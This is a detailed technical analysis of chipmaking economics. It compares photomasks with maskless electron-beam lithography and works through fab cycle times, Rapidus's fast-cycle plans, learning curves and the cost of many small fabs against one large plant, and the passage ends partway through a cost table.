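Each time a chip design is revised, the chipmaker has to wait for masks again. SemiAnalysis says each revision takes a few months and that Intel's Ice Lake server processor needed six before it shipped. Its successor, Sapphire Rapids, had gone through 12 versions by mid-2022, two years after the first chips ran. At 12 days per version, masks would account for at most five months of those two years. Better checking of the design before the first set of masks was made would have saved far more time than faster mask production.

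For a successful AI chip, though, even 12 days of sales are worth more than the masks. In August 2024, Nvidia said it had changed a mask for its Blackwell processor to improve yield, Fortune (2024) reported. The chip's functions stayed the same, according to Fierce Sensors, and Nvidia still expected to start production in the fourth quarter. If a product earns $3 billion a quarter (an invented but modest figure for Nvidia), a 12-day delay postpones about $400 million of sales. Christopher Progler of the mask maker Photronics says customers now worry more about delivery time than cost.

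Terafab's planned mask shop might save several days in each round of chip design, but most of the cut from months to weeks would have to come from faster wafer processing, packaging and testing. The shop would not be an unusual advantage, since chipmakers already make most EUV masks in their own shops. A small fab using EUV would probably have to buy its masks from an outside supplier, and Progler says this market still needs to develop.

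### The case for maskless tools

In *Accelerating Innovation With An E-Beam Lithography System*, Blais and Yeap argue for a direct-write machine from the Californian company Multibeam. Yeap works for Synopsys, which supplies the machine's data software. They say the machine lets a fab start writing as soon as it has the layout file, try a different design on every chip of a wafer, and correct a fault without ordering a mask. They accept that masks are cost-effective at very high volumes.

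Their argument is strongest for prototypes and varied small orders. Suppose a fab makes 50 products at 65 nm, with 20 wafers of each. At $700,000 a set, the masks cost $35 million, or $35,000 for each $3,300 wafer. If direct writing added $5,000 a wafer, it would cost $5 million in total. In Levinson's military example, new electronics for the whole fleet of 19 B-2 bombers might need only 19 chips and some spares, so a $10 million mask set would cost over $500,000 per aircraft.

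Some AI chips could benefit from maskless writing too. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes building one fixed AI model into a chip's circuits, so a new model would need a new chip. It estimates $2–3 million for a 28 nm mask set and 86 working chips per wafer for a small model. For an order of 10,000 chips, or about 116 wafers, a $2.5 million mask set would add about $21,500 per wafer, nearly five times the paper's $4,500 figure for the wafer itself. If maskless writing added $5,000 per wafer, it would cost less than the mask set for orders of up to 43,000 chips.

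The benefit for tuning a new process is narrower than Blais and Yeap suggest. Engineers need new patterns when they adjust the corrections for blur or compare transistor shapes, and writing 20 variants on one wafer could save several rounds of masks. But they can also put many variants on one test mask and reuse it for months. Much of the work on yield is changing etch times, temperatures and film thicknesses, which needs no new pattern.

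Direct writing also doesn't remove every step of mask making. Software still has to correct the design and turn it into instructions for the beams. A mask shop has to find and repair a flaw only once, but a direct writer redraws the whole pattern each time, and the fab has to look for its mistakes on the wafers.

### Why AI processors gain less

Masks add little to the cost of most AI processors because Nvidia orders them in such large numbers. At 39 working dies per wafer, a million large processors take about 25,600 wafers. A $20 million mask set adds $780 to each wafer, or $20 to each processor, while the silicon costs about $770 per working die. Even a $40 million set would add only 5% to the cost of the silicon. To compete on cost with the $20 million set, direct writing would have to add less than $780 a wafer, and any delay it caused in production would be a further disadvantage.

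Masks also have little effect on how soon new capacity opens. A large fab takes years to build and ramp up, so its customers can order masks long before the line is ready. In *Foundryecosystem Report*, LaPedus describes acute shortages of 3 nm foundry capacity as AI chips move to that process. A customer who already has masks but can't get wafers gains nothing from a maskless tool unless it comes with extra capacity for all the other steps.

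### Shared wafers and faster mask writers

A customer with a small order can also share the masks. In a shared-wafer run, often called a shuttle, the foundry puts several customers' designs on one mask set and processes them together. Tekmos' *Reducing the ASIC NRE* gives the example of a 20 by 20 mm field divided into 5 by 5 mm squares, which would let sixteen customers each pay about $140,000 towards a 28 nm set. The cost model in *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025) also charges each design for its share of the field.

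Sharing a mask set saves little on a full-size AI processor. An 800 mm² die takes up 93% of the largest field a scanner can expose, so its owner pays for nearly the whole set. A 25 mm² test version takes up 3%, or about $290,000 of a $10 million set. If shared runs start once a month, though, the average wait is about 15 days, which is longer than it takes to make a mask. A startup can also prove its design on an older process, which Aki Fujimura of the software company D2S says AI chip startups usually do.

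Multi-beam mask writers reduce the delay for customers who need their own set of masks. They draw with hundreds of thousands of electron beams at once, so a complicated pattern takes little longer than a simple one. In the *12th eBeam initiative survey*, conducted in 2023 (Fujimura and Willis, 2024), 95% of respondents agreed that EUV masks need these machines. Semiconductor Engineering's *Industry Luminaries Highlight Opportunities For Advancing The Non-EUV Leading Edge* reports that a cheaper model is going into a mask shop in Dresden, which could bring the benefit to older processes. But writing takes only half a day, so doubling the speed would save only about six hours, and quicker inspection and repair would help more.

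Mask makers may also soon have to handle larger plates. A high-NA scanner can expose only half the usual field with a six-inch mask, so a large die needs two masks, and their patterns must be carefully joined. TSMC (2026) announced a plan with ASML to move to 12-inch masks, which would remove the join and let scanners process more wafers. Mask shops would have to replace or redesign nearly all their tools. The two companies are aiming to have a pilot line by 2031 and to be ready for production by 2033.

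## Whether electron beams can write wafers fast enough

Engineers have used electron beams for lithography since the 1970s. De Boer (2023) notes in *Multi e-beam direct write* that the technique has been limited by throughput, never by resolution. The best direct-write machines expose one or two wafers an hour, while an EUV scanner exposes about 200.

### Charge, area and current

A source sends electrons through a vacuum, and lenses made of electric or magnetic fields focus them to a spot a few nanometres wide. Deflectors move the spot across the wafer, and a switch called a blanker pushes the beam aside wherever the pattern has a gap. In the resist, the beam's electrons knock others loose, and these cause the same kind of chemical change as EUV or X-ray exposure.

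The resist needs a certain amount of electric charge per unit area, called the dose. If D is the dose, A the exposed area and I the beam current, the writing time is at least

t = D × A / I

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². Suppose the pattern covers half of it and the resist needs 30 microcoulombs (µC) per cm². The beam must then deliver about 0.011 coulombs. At 100 wafers an hour, it has 36 seconds to deliver that charge, which requires a current of 0.3 milliamperes (mA). Loading and aligning the wafer take extra time.

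The 30 µC figure comes from the Dutch company Mapper Lithography. In the 2008 design paper *MAPPER*, Slot, Wieland and colleagues derived it from shot noise, the same random variation that affects Substrate's X-rays. They wanted the dose to vary by no more than 5% at three standard deviations. If N electrons land on a spot, three standard deviations are 3/√N of the average, so N must be at least 3,600. They used 4,000 electrons for each 45 by 45 nm square.

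Finer features need a higher dose. A 13 nm square has a twelfth of the area of a 45 nm square, so it needs 12 times the dose to receive as many electrons. Writing 100 wafers an hour would then take about 3.5 mA of beam current. A more sensitive resist wouldn't solve this, because exposing it with fewer electrons would make the pattern noisier.

### Why one beam is too slow

Electrons repel one another, so a stronger beam makes a blurrier spot. *Space charge effects in e-beam projection lithography*, a Bell Labs paper from 2000, calls this effect perhaps the biggest challenge for designers of fast machines. Slot and colleagues give 0.2 microamperes (µA) as the typical limit for one beam at 45 nm resolution. At that current, writing the half-covered wafer takes almost 15 hours, about 3,000 times as long as on an EUV scanner. Groves also puts the gap at a factor of at least 1,000 in *Electron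 beam lithography, the first fifty years, and prospects for the future*, and attributes it to this repulsion and to the beam drawing a pattern bit by bit, while a scanner projects it from a mask in a single sweep.

A single electron beam can still be fast enough for the Minimal Fab's wafers or the small pieces that Fab2 uses. Exposing half the area of a 1 cm² piece takes 15 µC of charge, which a 0.2 µA beam delivers in 75 seconds.

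A higher voltage reduces the blur, because faster electrons have less time to push each other aside. But faster electrons also pass through the resist more easily, so the resist needs a larger dose, and they heat the wafer more. Mapper chose 5,000 volts, at which its planned beam current of 150 µA would deliver 0.75 watts, compared with 15 watts at 100,000 volts. Warming silicon by 0.1 °C stretches a 26 mm field by about 7 nm, nearly all of the 8 nm alignment error that the design allowed.

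Designers can also divide the current among thousands of beams, but then they have to send each beam its own part of the pattern. Slot and colleagues split every 45 nm feature into 20 by 20 pixels so they could position its edges accurately. A field of 26 by 33 mm then has 170 trillion pixels, and the machine has 1.7 seconds to write it. At one bit per pixel, the machine needs 100 terabits a second to write only 15 wafers an hour. Larger pixels with several dose levels need less data. Compression helps too, but *Lossless Layout Image Compression Algorithms for Electron-Beam Direct-Write Lithography* (2015) points out that a decoder beside the beams has to unpack the pattern as fast as they write it.

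### Mapper and REBL

Mapper's design split the electrons from one source into 13,000 beams, each with its own tiny lenses and a blanker controlled by light from an optical fibre. In 2007 the company tested a version with 110 beams. Of the 99 that reached the sample, 72 wrote clear 45 nm lines, 25 were out of focus and two had broken fibres. This was good for a demonstration, but a production machine must not ruin chips when beams fail, so Mapper planned to write every wafer twice, which doubled the current it needed.

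Its first product, the FLX-1200, had 65,000 beams. *Performance validation of Mapper's FLX-1200* (2019) reports that the machine, at the French research institute CEA-Leti in Grenoble, wrote one 300 mm wafer an hour and could print patterns for processes down to 28 nm. In tests there, it aligned layers to within 15 to 25 nm, while a leading-edge process needs alignment to within about 1 nm.

Mapper, which had about 270 employees, went bankrupt on 28 December 2018. According to Computable's *Mapper Lithography is failliet wellicht doorstart* (2018), Mapper's accountants had warned every year that it might not survive, and the Dutch government had just demanded repayment of its loans to the company. A month later, ASML (2019) announced that it was buying Mapper's patents and other intellectual property and would offer jobs to most of the staff. The bankruptcy doesn't show that Mapper's machine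 had reached a physical limit, but investors would probably have been more patient if it had written ten wafers an hour, as Mapper originally planned.

The American inspection-tool maker KLA-Tencor tried a different design called REBL (reflective electron beam lithography). REBL bounced electrons off a chip with about a million tiny mirrors that the machine could switch on or off individually. Petric, Bevis and colleagues (2009), in *REBL nanowriter*, aimed for five to seven wafers an hour at 45 nm, with a data rate of about one terabit a second.

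KLA-Tencor then changed the target to 16 nm to suit commercial chipmakers. McCord, Petric and colleagues explain in *REBL* that this meant smaller pixels and a weaker beam, so the machine would need more columns (complete sets of electron optics) to maintain its speed. A reader commenting on a trade article about REBL credits Fabian Pease of Stanford University with a rule that writing speed falls with the fourth power of feature size. By that rule, going from 45 to 16 nm would make each column about 60 times slower. The higher dose presumably accounts for half of the exponent and the weaker beam for the rest.

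Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-beam Sees The Light* reports that DARPA had put more than $100 million into REBL. Several people told the magazine that KLA-Tencor was leaving the project to concentrate on inspection, but the company declined to comment. Zywno, who had worked on REBL, later gave its speed as roughly one wafer an hour in *Electron beam throughput from raster to imaging* (2016), but thought the design could eventually approach the speed of optical scanners.

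### Why the same beams succeeded on masks

The Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication built a column with 262,144 beams and a planned total current of 1 µA. In the 2013 paper *Electron multibeam technology for mask and wafer writing*, IMS engineers Platzgummer, Klein and Loeschner estimated that writing 100 wafers an hour would need more than 2 mA, about 2,000 times as much current. The formula gives almost the same answer. At the dose they expected for fine mask patterns, 100 µC per cm², covering a whole wafer in 36 seconds takes 1.96 mA.

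Platzgummer and colleagues wrote that to get there, engineers would first have to shrink the column until 50 to 100 fitted above one wafer, for a total current of about 200 µA. A fab would then run 10 to 20 of these machines as a group. The researchers thought this was technically possible but "a great challenge", and that the data system would need heavy investment as well.

IMS concentrated on masks, for which a current of 1 µA was enough. Its machines could write a mask in under ten hours, which is acceptable because one mask can print thousands of wafers. *A multibeam mask writer for nodes of 11nm or less* gives their data rate as 120 gigabits a second, about a thousandth of what Mapper's design required.

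De Boer, whose name is also on the 2008 Mapper paper, argues that EUV settled which technology would succeed older optical scanners. It left two problems: making the masks, which multi-beam machines solved, and serving customers who need few wafers, which is still unsolved. But EUV can't fully explain the failures, because KLA-Tencor reportedly left the field several years before EUV entered mass production. Semiconductor Engineering wrote at the time that only a few chipmakers were still interested in direct writing.

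### The machines available now

Multibeam, the Californian company for which Blais and Yeap made the case against masks, takes a simpler approach. Lapedus reports that Multibeam's new MBX system can have about 18 miniature columns, each with one beam. According to Multibeam's *Our Products*, a system can have up to three writing chambers and uses 5,000 volts, as Mapper's design did. SecureFoundry, a Texan company that makes chips for defence and commercial customers, runs a machine with thousands of times as many beams. SecureFoundry (2025) says the machine's design is based on one "originally pioneered in Europe".

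| | Multibeam MBX | SecureFoundry |
|---|---|---|
| Beams | About 18 | 65,000 |
| Resolution | 30 nm for isolated features, 50 nm for dense ones | Suited to 22–65 nm processes |
| Speed | 1–2 wafers an hour per chamber | A 100 mm wafer in 15 minutes |
| Buyers | National Tsing Hua University (SkyWater has an earlier model) | Runs the machine itself and sells services |
| Intended uses | Packaging, photonics, quantum devices, chip IDs | Defence chips, research, prototypes |

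Multibeam's speed is believable if the patterns are fairly coarse. Eighteen beams of 0.2 µA together carry 3.6 µA, which would expose half of a 300 mm wafer at 30 µC per cm² in 49 minutes. The company also advertises up to 25 wafers an hour for writing a unique identity into each chip. At that rate, with the same current and dose, the beams could expose only about 2% of each wafer, but an identity code needs very little space. Neither figure is much evidence of how fast the beams could write a dense processor layer.

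SecureFoundry's machine probably descends from Mapper's. It has the same number of beams as the FLX-1200 and also writes each wafer in two passes. *Rapid Nanofabrication with Maskless Multi-Electron Beam Direct Write System*, a poster by the company and the University of Connecticut, cites only one source, a Mapper paper. Dallas Innovates reports that SecureFoundry has a site in Eindhoven in the Netherlands. A 300 mm wafer has nine times the area of a 100 mm one, so it would take SecureFoundry's machine two and a quarter hours at the rate it writes the smaller wafer. That is slower than the FLX-1200, though SecureFoundry may have used a different dose or pattern.

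Multibeam delivered its first production system to the American foundry SkyWater in 2024, for prototypes and small production runs. In July 2026, Multibeam (2026) announced an order from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, which expects its machine in 2027 and will use it for research with Taiwanese chipmakers. Burn Lin, a professor there who spent 15 years at TSMC, praised the machine's speed "in comparison to single-beam systems", which are much slower than optical scanners.

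Some customers choose electron beams for reasons other than avoiding masks. Silicon carbide wafers, used for power devices, often bend, so an optical machine can't keep the whole surface in focus. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Use of E-Beam Lithography to Optimize Lithography Patterning on SiC Wafers*, used a Multibeam machine on a wafer whose height varied by 45 µm. The machine mapped the surface, adjusted the focus of each beam and wrote lines between 195 and 201 nm wide. Several of the researchers work for Multibeam, but the measurements support the claim that its beams can handle uneven wafers.

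Neither company is trying to replace scanners in large fabs. Lapedus says the MBX isn't really aimed at leading-edge processors. SecureFoundry's founder, Lex Keen, says the company's approach "will create new customers for large, leading-edge fabs" by letting those customers test designs before ordering in volume.

### How many machines a large fab would need

A fab with 50,000 wafer starts per month and 20 critical layers must make a million exposures a month. An electron-beam machine that writes one wafer an hour without pause makes 730 a month, so the fab would need about 1,400 of them. Seven EUV scanners could do the same work if they also ran without pause, at 200 wafers an hour. Writing all 80 layers with electron beams would take about 5,500 machines.

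The table shows how the number falls as the machines get faster. The last column gives the price at which a machine would match the cost per exposure of an EUV scanner that handles 200 wafers an hour and costs $225 million, the price Patel and colleagues use. This calculation assumes both machines last equally long and run for the same share of the time.

| Wafers an hour | Machines for 20 layers | Machines for 80 layers | Price to match EUV |
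|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 5,500 | $1.1 million |
| 10 | 140 | 550 | $11 million |
| 100 | 14 | 55 | $113 million |

Even at $1.1 million each, 1,400 machines would take up a lot of space and lengthen production. A two-chamber MBX takes up 32.6 m² including room for servicing, so 1,400 chambers would need about 23,000 m², more than half of the cleanroom in Exyte's large fab. A pod of 25 wafers would spend 25 hours at a single machine for each layer, which adds three weeks to the cycle time over 20 layers. The fab could reduce this delay by splitting each pod among several machines, but it would then have to keep more machines precisely matched.

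These figures are too favorable to electron beams, because today's machines reach one wafer an hour only on patterns that are much too coarse. Features of 13 nm need 12 times the dose, so the same current would take 12 hours to write one wafer, and the fab would need over 16,000 machines for its 20 critical layers. Alignment is also a problem. Multibeam gives a typical alignment error of less than 30% of the line width, which is under 15 nm for 50 nm lines.

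### What would change the answer

For a large fab, each electron-beam machine would have to write about 100 wafers an hour at 13 nm and cost no more than about $113 million. Savings on masks raise that price limit by only about a quarter if the fab makes 50,000 wafers of each design. A machine that wrote ten wafers an hour and cost $5 million would also be competitive on price, but the fab would need 140 of them.

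A small line can use much slower machines because it can't keep an EUV scanner busy. Suppose an electron-beam machine costs $10 million, writes one wafer an hour and works 80% of the time. A line with 500 wafer starts per month and 20 critical layers would need 18 machines, for $180 million. That is less than the price of one scanner, and the line would also save the cost of EUV masks. Above about 640 wafer starts per month, the scanner becomes cheaper.

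This works, though, only if the machine can keep up that speed at EUV resolution. If 13 nm features took 12 hours a wafer, the break-even would fall to about 50 wafer starts per month. For 50 nm features, the machine competes with older optical scanners, which are much cheaper than EUV machines and can print lines down to 38 nm in one exposure.

Writing less of the wafer with electron beams could bring a bigger gain. Multibeam proposed that an optical scanner print long parallel lines and that electron beams only cut them where the circuit needs gaps. Platzgummer and colleagues cite an estimate that the cuts cover 5% of the wafer. At 100 µC per cm², 100 wafers an hour would take about 0.1 mA, half of what they hoped to get from one machine with 50 to 100 columns. But 0.1 mA is still about a hundred times the current of IMS's mask writer. The fab would also still need its scanners, and the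 cuts would have to align very accurately with the lines.

AI chips could benefit sooner from electron beams in packaging, where the wiring between dies is much coarser than the wiring inside them. Dies often end up slightly out of place in a package. An electron beam can adjust the wires to meet them because it doesn't need a mask, which prints the same pattern every time. A packaging line writing four layers on each of 10,000 wafers a month would need about 37 chambers at 1.5 wafers an hour. Optical machines already print wiring of this size much faster, so electron beams would be worth using only where better-placed wires saved enough expensive packages to make up for the slower writing.

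## Whether small lines learn and deliver faster

A wafer in a large fab spends most of its cycle time waiting, so a slow machine matters less than it seems. Supporters of small lines want to cut this waiting so that customers get chips sooner and engineers see the results of each change sooner. The case for large fabs is that engineers need many wafers to learn much from a result.

### Where the months go

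Rapidus, a newcomer in Hokkaido, told a 2025 conference that the typical cycle time for advanced chips was 120 days (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*), but Kazunari Ishimaru of Rapidus says it is nearly six months.

Many tools process one wafer at a time, but wafers travel in pods of 25. Suppose each of 1,000 steps takes 2.4 minutes per wafer, or 40 hours of processing in total. A pod then occupies each tool for an hour, and each wafer spends 57.6 minutes of that hour waiting for the other 24. Over 1,000 steps, this waiting adds 40 days. Furnaces and cleaning baths that process many wafers together add further delay, because pods wait until there are enough wafers to fill the furnace or bath.

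Pods also queue for busy tools. If they arrive at random and processing times vary just as randomly, the average wait for a single tool is

W = s × u / (1 − u)

where s is the average time a pod occupies the tool and u is the share of time the tool is in use. The table takes s as one hour and adds the wait when ten identical tools share one queue.

| Share of time in use | Wait with one tool | Wait with ten tools |
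|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | Under a minute |
| 80% | 4 hours | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 9 hours | 40 minutes |
| 95% | 19 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |

In a large fab with ten tools of each kind, each in use 90% of the time, the whole cycle takes about 70 days. At 95%, it takes 110 days. A line with only one tool of each kind would take over a year at 90%. To keep its queues as short as the large fab's at 90%, it would have to leave its tools idle 60% of the time, more than doubling the equipment cost per wafer.

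Smaller pods help much more. With one wafer per pod, all the times in this example shrink by a factor of 25, and the single-tool line finishes a wafer in 17 days at 90% use. A large fab would take about three days if it could move the wafers fast enough, but at 50,000 wafer starts a month it would have to make 19 deliveries a second. A line with 500 wafer starts a month would make one delivery every five seconds, so single-wafer transport is far more practical there.

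Little's law connects cycle time to the number of wafers in the fab:

wafers in process = output rate × cycle time

A fab that finishes 25,000 wafers a month and takes 120 days to make each one has 100,000 in process. If each wafer takes 50 days, it has about 42,000. A fault near the start of the process that goes unnoticed until the final test could affect nearly all the wafers in process, so a shorter cycle limits the damage. Inspection between steps should catch many faults earlier.

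### Texas Instruments' three-day wafers

Texas Instruments (TI) used its Microelectronics Manufacturing Science and Technology (MMST) programme, which DARPA and the US Air Force funded, to test how fast a line could run. TI processed every wafer individually, even in steps normally done in batches. *Fast-cycle-time single-wafer IC manufacturing* describes a "minifactory" of 34 single-wafer processors that used rapid thermal processing, which heats one wafer quickly, instead of batch furnaces.

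*Exploring the limits of cycle time for VLSI processing* (Doering and Reed, 1994) describes a line that made a 0.35 µm CMOS test chip, with 13 masks and about 150 steps, in under 72 hours. Processing took 9.4 of those hours, and the theoretical minimum for the whole cycle was 17.5 hours.

MMST's record works out to less than six hours per mask layer. In *Fab Automation* (Helms, 2000), a TI research director compared it with TI's combined research and production fab, which took just under 18 hours per layer with pods of 25 wafers. MMST's chip had about 12 steps per layer, close to the number in a modern process with 1,000 steps and 80 layers. Such a process would take about 20 days at MMST's speed and about 60 at the other fab's. But MMST was an experimental line that didn't have to keep expensive tools busy with customers' orders.

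Bob Doering, who managed the programme, predicted that nearly all chipmaking could be single-wafer by the end of the 1990s. Large chipmakers still use batches for many cleaning, oxidation and annealing steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. The likely reason, given in a reader's comment on the article, is that batches are faster. If a bath cleans 24 wafers in 15 minutes, a tool that takes 15 minutes per wafer needs six hours to clean the same number. Single-wafer cleaners can use faster recipes and several chambers, but they have a large difference in speed to make up.

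### Rapidus and its 50-day promise

Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time at every step that forms the transistors and wiring. It promises a cycle time of 50 days, or 15 days for urgent orders. At 80 layers, 50 days is 15 hours per layer, only a little faster than TI's 1999 result with ordinary pods. The 15-day target is 4.5 hours per layer, which would beat the MMST record on a much harder process.

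Wafers processed one at a time still wait for one another in a pod. In a simulation in Ishimaru's slides, using pods of 13 wafers instead of 25 shortens the cycle further. The simulation comes from a paper that Atsuyoshi Koike, now Rapidus's chief executive, presented in 2000.

Rapidus made impressive early progress. Converge Digest (2025) reports that it broke ground in September 2023, received its first EUV scanner in December 2024 and started its first wafers in June 2025. It had working 2 nm transistors on 10 July, 12 days after starting the wafers and 22 months after groundbreaking. The test wafers probably had far fewer layers than a finished processor, so the 12 days are weak evidence about whether Rapidus can meet the 50-day target.

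Progress since then has been slower. The next test was SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. An advanced chip has hundreds of millions of SRAM cells, usually with six transistors each, so a process can make good individual transistors and still fail at SRAM. Eastmoney's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said in November 2026 that Rapidus couldn't yet make usable SRAM. They said it had needed stable production by the summer and was at least months behind. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, also thought the 2027 production date was at risk. EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026) reported that Rapidus called its research confidential and kept its target of mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027.

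In December, Rapidus set separate production targets for standard and AI chips. Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, cites a *Nikkei Asia* report that production of standard chips will still start between October 2027 and March 2028, in small volumes, while full production of AI chips will wait until fiscal 2028 or later, at least four and a half years after groundbreaking. Faisal also mentions reports that yields are improving slowly, but gives no figure.

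Public funding for Rapidus exceeds ¥2.35 trillion, or about $16 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. At IBS's rate, a 2 nm fab with 25,000 wafer starts per month would cost $14 billion, though Rapidus also has to pay for developing its process. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027* says the company wants to begin with 6,000 wafer starts per month and reach 25,000 within a year. Rapidus still had no committed volume customer in July 2026, though James counted 60 potential ones.

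Rapidus isn't slow for a newcomer, since even TSMC allows five to seven years for a new process and fab. But 16 months passed between its first transistors and the reports about SRAM, enough time for nine consecutive 50-day cycles. Either Rapidus hasn't reached the 50-day cycle it promised, or cycles that short haven't been enough to speed up development.

### What production volume teaches

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how experience lowers the cost of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, using quarterly shipments of seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992. On average, the cost per chip fell by 20% each time a company's experience doubled. Most of the drop came from higher yield, the share of chips that work. As many as 90% of chips can fail when production of a new generation starts, but fewer than 10% fail once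 the maker has enough experience.

A company learned three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. Little of this learning carried over to the next generation of chips, and the effect was marginally significant in only two of the seven generations. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* later found smaller learning effects in DRAM after accounting for companies that make several products. The effects were largest early in a product's life.

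The best recent estimate for other chips is similar, at a learning rate of 22%. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) derived it in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* from the prices chip designers paid foundries between 2004 and 2019. The rate falls to 4.5% if the model ignores learning spillovers between products and between countries. The researchers had to infer costs from prices and could identify only the foundry's country, so the 22% depends heavily on how they modelled these spillovers.

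Goldberg and colleagues suggest that knowledge spreads partly through customers and toolmakers, such as ASML, that work with several foundries. This helps a small newcomer that buys standard tools. A company that invents its own tools, as Fab2 does, has to learn more on its own.

This evidence doesn't prove that volume causes the learning. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) cites studies that link improvement to the number of quality projects, or to the capacity a company sets aside for experiments. Large producers usually have more of both, but a small line with good engineers might learn faster than its output suggests.

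Published yields for current processes are rare. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* says a new advanced design takes about a year to reach a commercial yield, and that Rapidus is aiming for three to six months.

### Copying a process exactly

Fifty lines with 500 wafer starts per month each make as many wafers as one fab with 25,000. If the lines share everything they learn, they gain the same experience as the large fab. If they learn from each other only as much as the rival companies in Irwin and Klenow's study did, each line's costs would be about 40% higher than the large fab's. If they learn only as much as Goldberg and colleagues estimate that foundries in different countries learn from each other, costs would be nearly twice as high as the large fab's. Lines with one owner should do better than both estimates, but they would have to work at sharing what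 they learn.

In Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), former Intel chairman Craig Barrett recalls that in the 1980s the company had six plants that nominally ran the same technology but used different equipment and recipes. Moving a product from one to another was "next to impossible", so Barrett told senior managers that every factory would now be the same.

Under the resulting method, Copy Exactly, Intel perfects a process in a development fab and then reproduces everything in its other fabs, down to the paint. Engineers may not change the recipe until the new fab has high yields at high volume. The steps affect one another, so a slightly different furnace temperature can make earlier adjustments useless. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998), by an Intel engineer, reports that uncontrolled changes limited output on the company's 1 µm process and that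 copying raised output on three later processes.

Terwiesch and Xu's model supports freezing the recipe when engineers understand a process poorly at first, learning is difficult, demand grows quickly and the product soon becomes obsolete. All four conditions apply to a new AI chip. But the Intel Foundation partly funded their work, and they note that most competitors preferred to keep improving the process while increasing production. Copying also commits a company to the tools in its development fab. A marketing director at one toolmaker complained that Intel used some of the oldest equipment in the business. The analyst Richard Doherty told China Daily (2006) that he saw no scientific evidence that copying gave Intel an edge.

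Intel had about half a dozen fabs to keep matched. Fifty small lines would each have their own water supply and maintenance team, and each improvement would have to work on every line. Factory-built lines could start out nearly identical, but they would diverge as parts wore at different rates and technicians made repairs differently. Irwin and Klenow quote opposing views on how well plants can share what they learn. IBM engineers said that better yields at one plant soon spread to the others, while a study of Japanese chipmakers found that the gains transferred only partially. The IBM engineers credited careful measurement and regular exchanges between two plants, which would be harder to organise among fifty.

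### More experiments or more wafers

Suppose engineers want to know whether a change reduces the number of fatal defects. They process one group of wafers with the change and one without. For an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × D / (A × δ²)

wafers, where D is the defect density, A the usable area of a wafer and δ the reduction in defect density. An improvement a tenth as large therefore needs 100 times as many wafers. The table starts from 0.1 defects per cm² and compares a line that has 500 wafer starts per month and a 50-day cycle with a fab that has 50,000 and a 120-day cycle. Each puts all its wafers into the test until it has enough.

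| Fewer defects per cm² | Yield of an 8 cm² die | Wafers needed | Small, fast line | Large, slow fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45% to 67% | 2 | 50 days | 120 days |
| 0.01 | 45% to 49% | 46 | 53 days | 120 days |
| 0.001 | 44.9% to 45.3% | 4,600 | 330 days | 123 days |

Engineers can detect all but the smallest improvements sooner on a small line. This is an advantage early on, when a few serious faults probably cause most of the losses. When nearly every large die fails, engineers don't need thousands of wafers to see whether a change has helped.

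But the large fab can run many tests at once. It could use 1% of its wafers for tests, matching the small line's entire output, and sell the rest, while the small line can't sell any wafer it uses for a test. The large fab can also process test wafers first. Rapidus's own figures suggest that priority treatment cuts a 50-day cycle to 15 days, and a large fab could do the same for its test wafers without speeding up normal production.

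Better inspection reduces the number of wafers needed to find a fault. A fault that adds 0.001 defects per cm² leaves about 0.7 defects on each wafer. If an inspection tool can recognise them, it will find about seven on ten wafers, and engineers won't need to count thousands of dead chips. But some electrical faults are buried or too small to see, and finding those still takes many wafers.

For large AI dies, volume matters more than speed once the process basically works. Cutting defects from 0.1 to 0.05 per cm² may mean fixing fifty faults that each add 0.001 defects per cm². Fixing them raises the yield of an 8 cm² die by about half, but that of a 0.5 cm² die by only about three percentage points. A small line that makes small dies can therefore leave most of these faults unfixed. A company that wants large dies could develop the process on a quick line and then copy it into a large fab,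 much as Intel does with its development fab.

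## Many small units or one large plant

Engineers can add capacity by enlarging one plant (scaling up) or by building more copies of a small one (numbering up). A larger plant usually costs less per unit of capacity, but a company that builds the same small plant a hundred times gets better at building it. Energy and chemical companies have tried both, and their results give some idea of how cheap mass-produced fabs like those Fab2 plans could become.

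### Scale against learning

Suppose a plant's cost is proportional to its capacity raised to the power a, the scale exponent. If a were 1, doubling the capacity would double the cost, but a is usually lower. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* (Pratama, Gidden and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a spherical tank. The material it needs is proportional to its surface area and its capacity is proportional to its volume, so a is 2/3. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), which estimates the cost of large fermentation plants, uses values of around 0.6 for most equipment.

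If a company replaces one large plant with N plants of 1/N the capacity, each small plant costs N^(−a) times as much as the large one. Together they cost

N × N^(−a) = N^(1−a)

times as much. For 100 plants and a = 0.6, that is 6.3 times.

Learning narrows the gap. The learning rate L is the fall in unit cost each time the number of units built doubles. It converts to an exponent, b = −log₂(1 − L), so that the nth plant costs n^(−b) times as much as the first. At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. The second plant then costs 80% as much as the first, and the hundredth costs 23% as much. Adding up all N plants gives approximately

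total cost ≈ N^(1−a−b) / (1 − b)

again as a multiple of the large plant's cost. With 100 plants and 20% learning, the total is about 2.1 times the cost of the large plant if a is 0.6, and about 1.3 times if a is 0.7. The table adds up the plants one by one, because the formula runs slightly high.

| Learning rate | Cost of 100 small plants, a = 0.6 | a = 0.7 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
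| 10% | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
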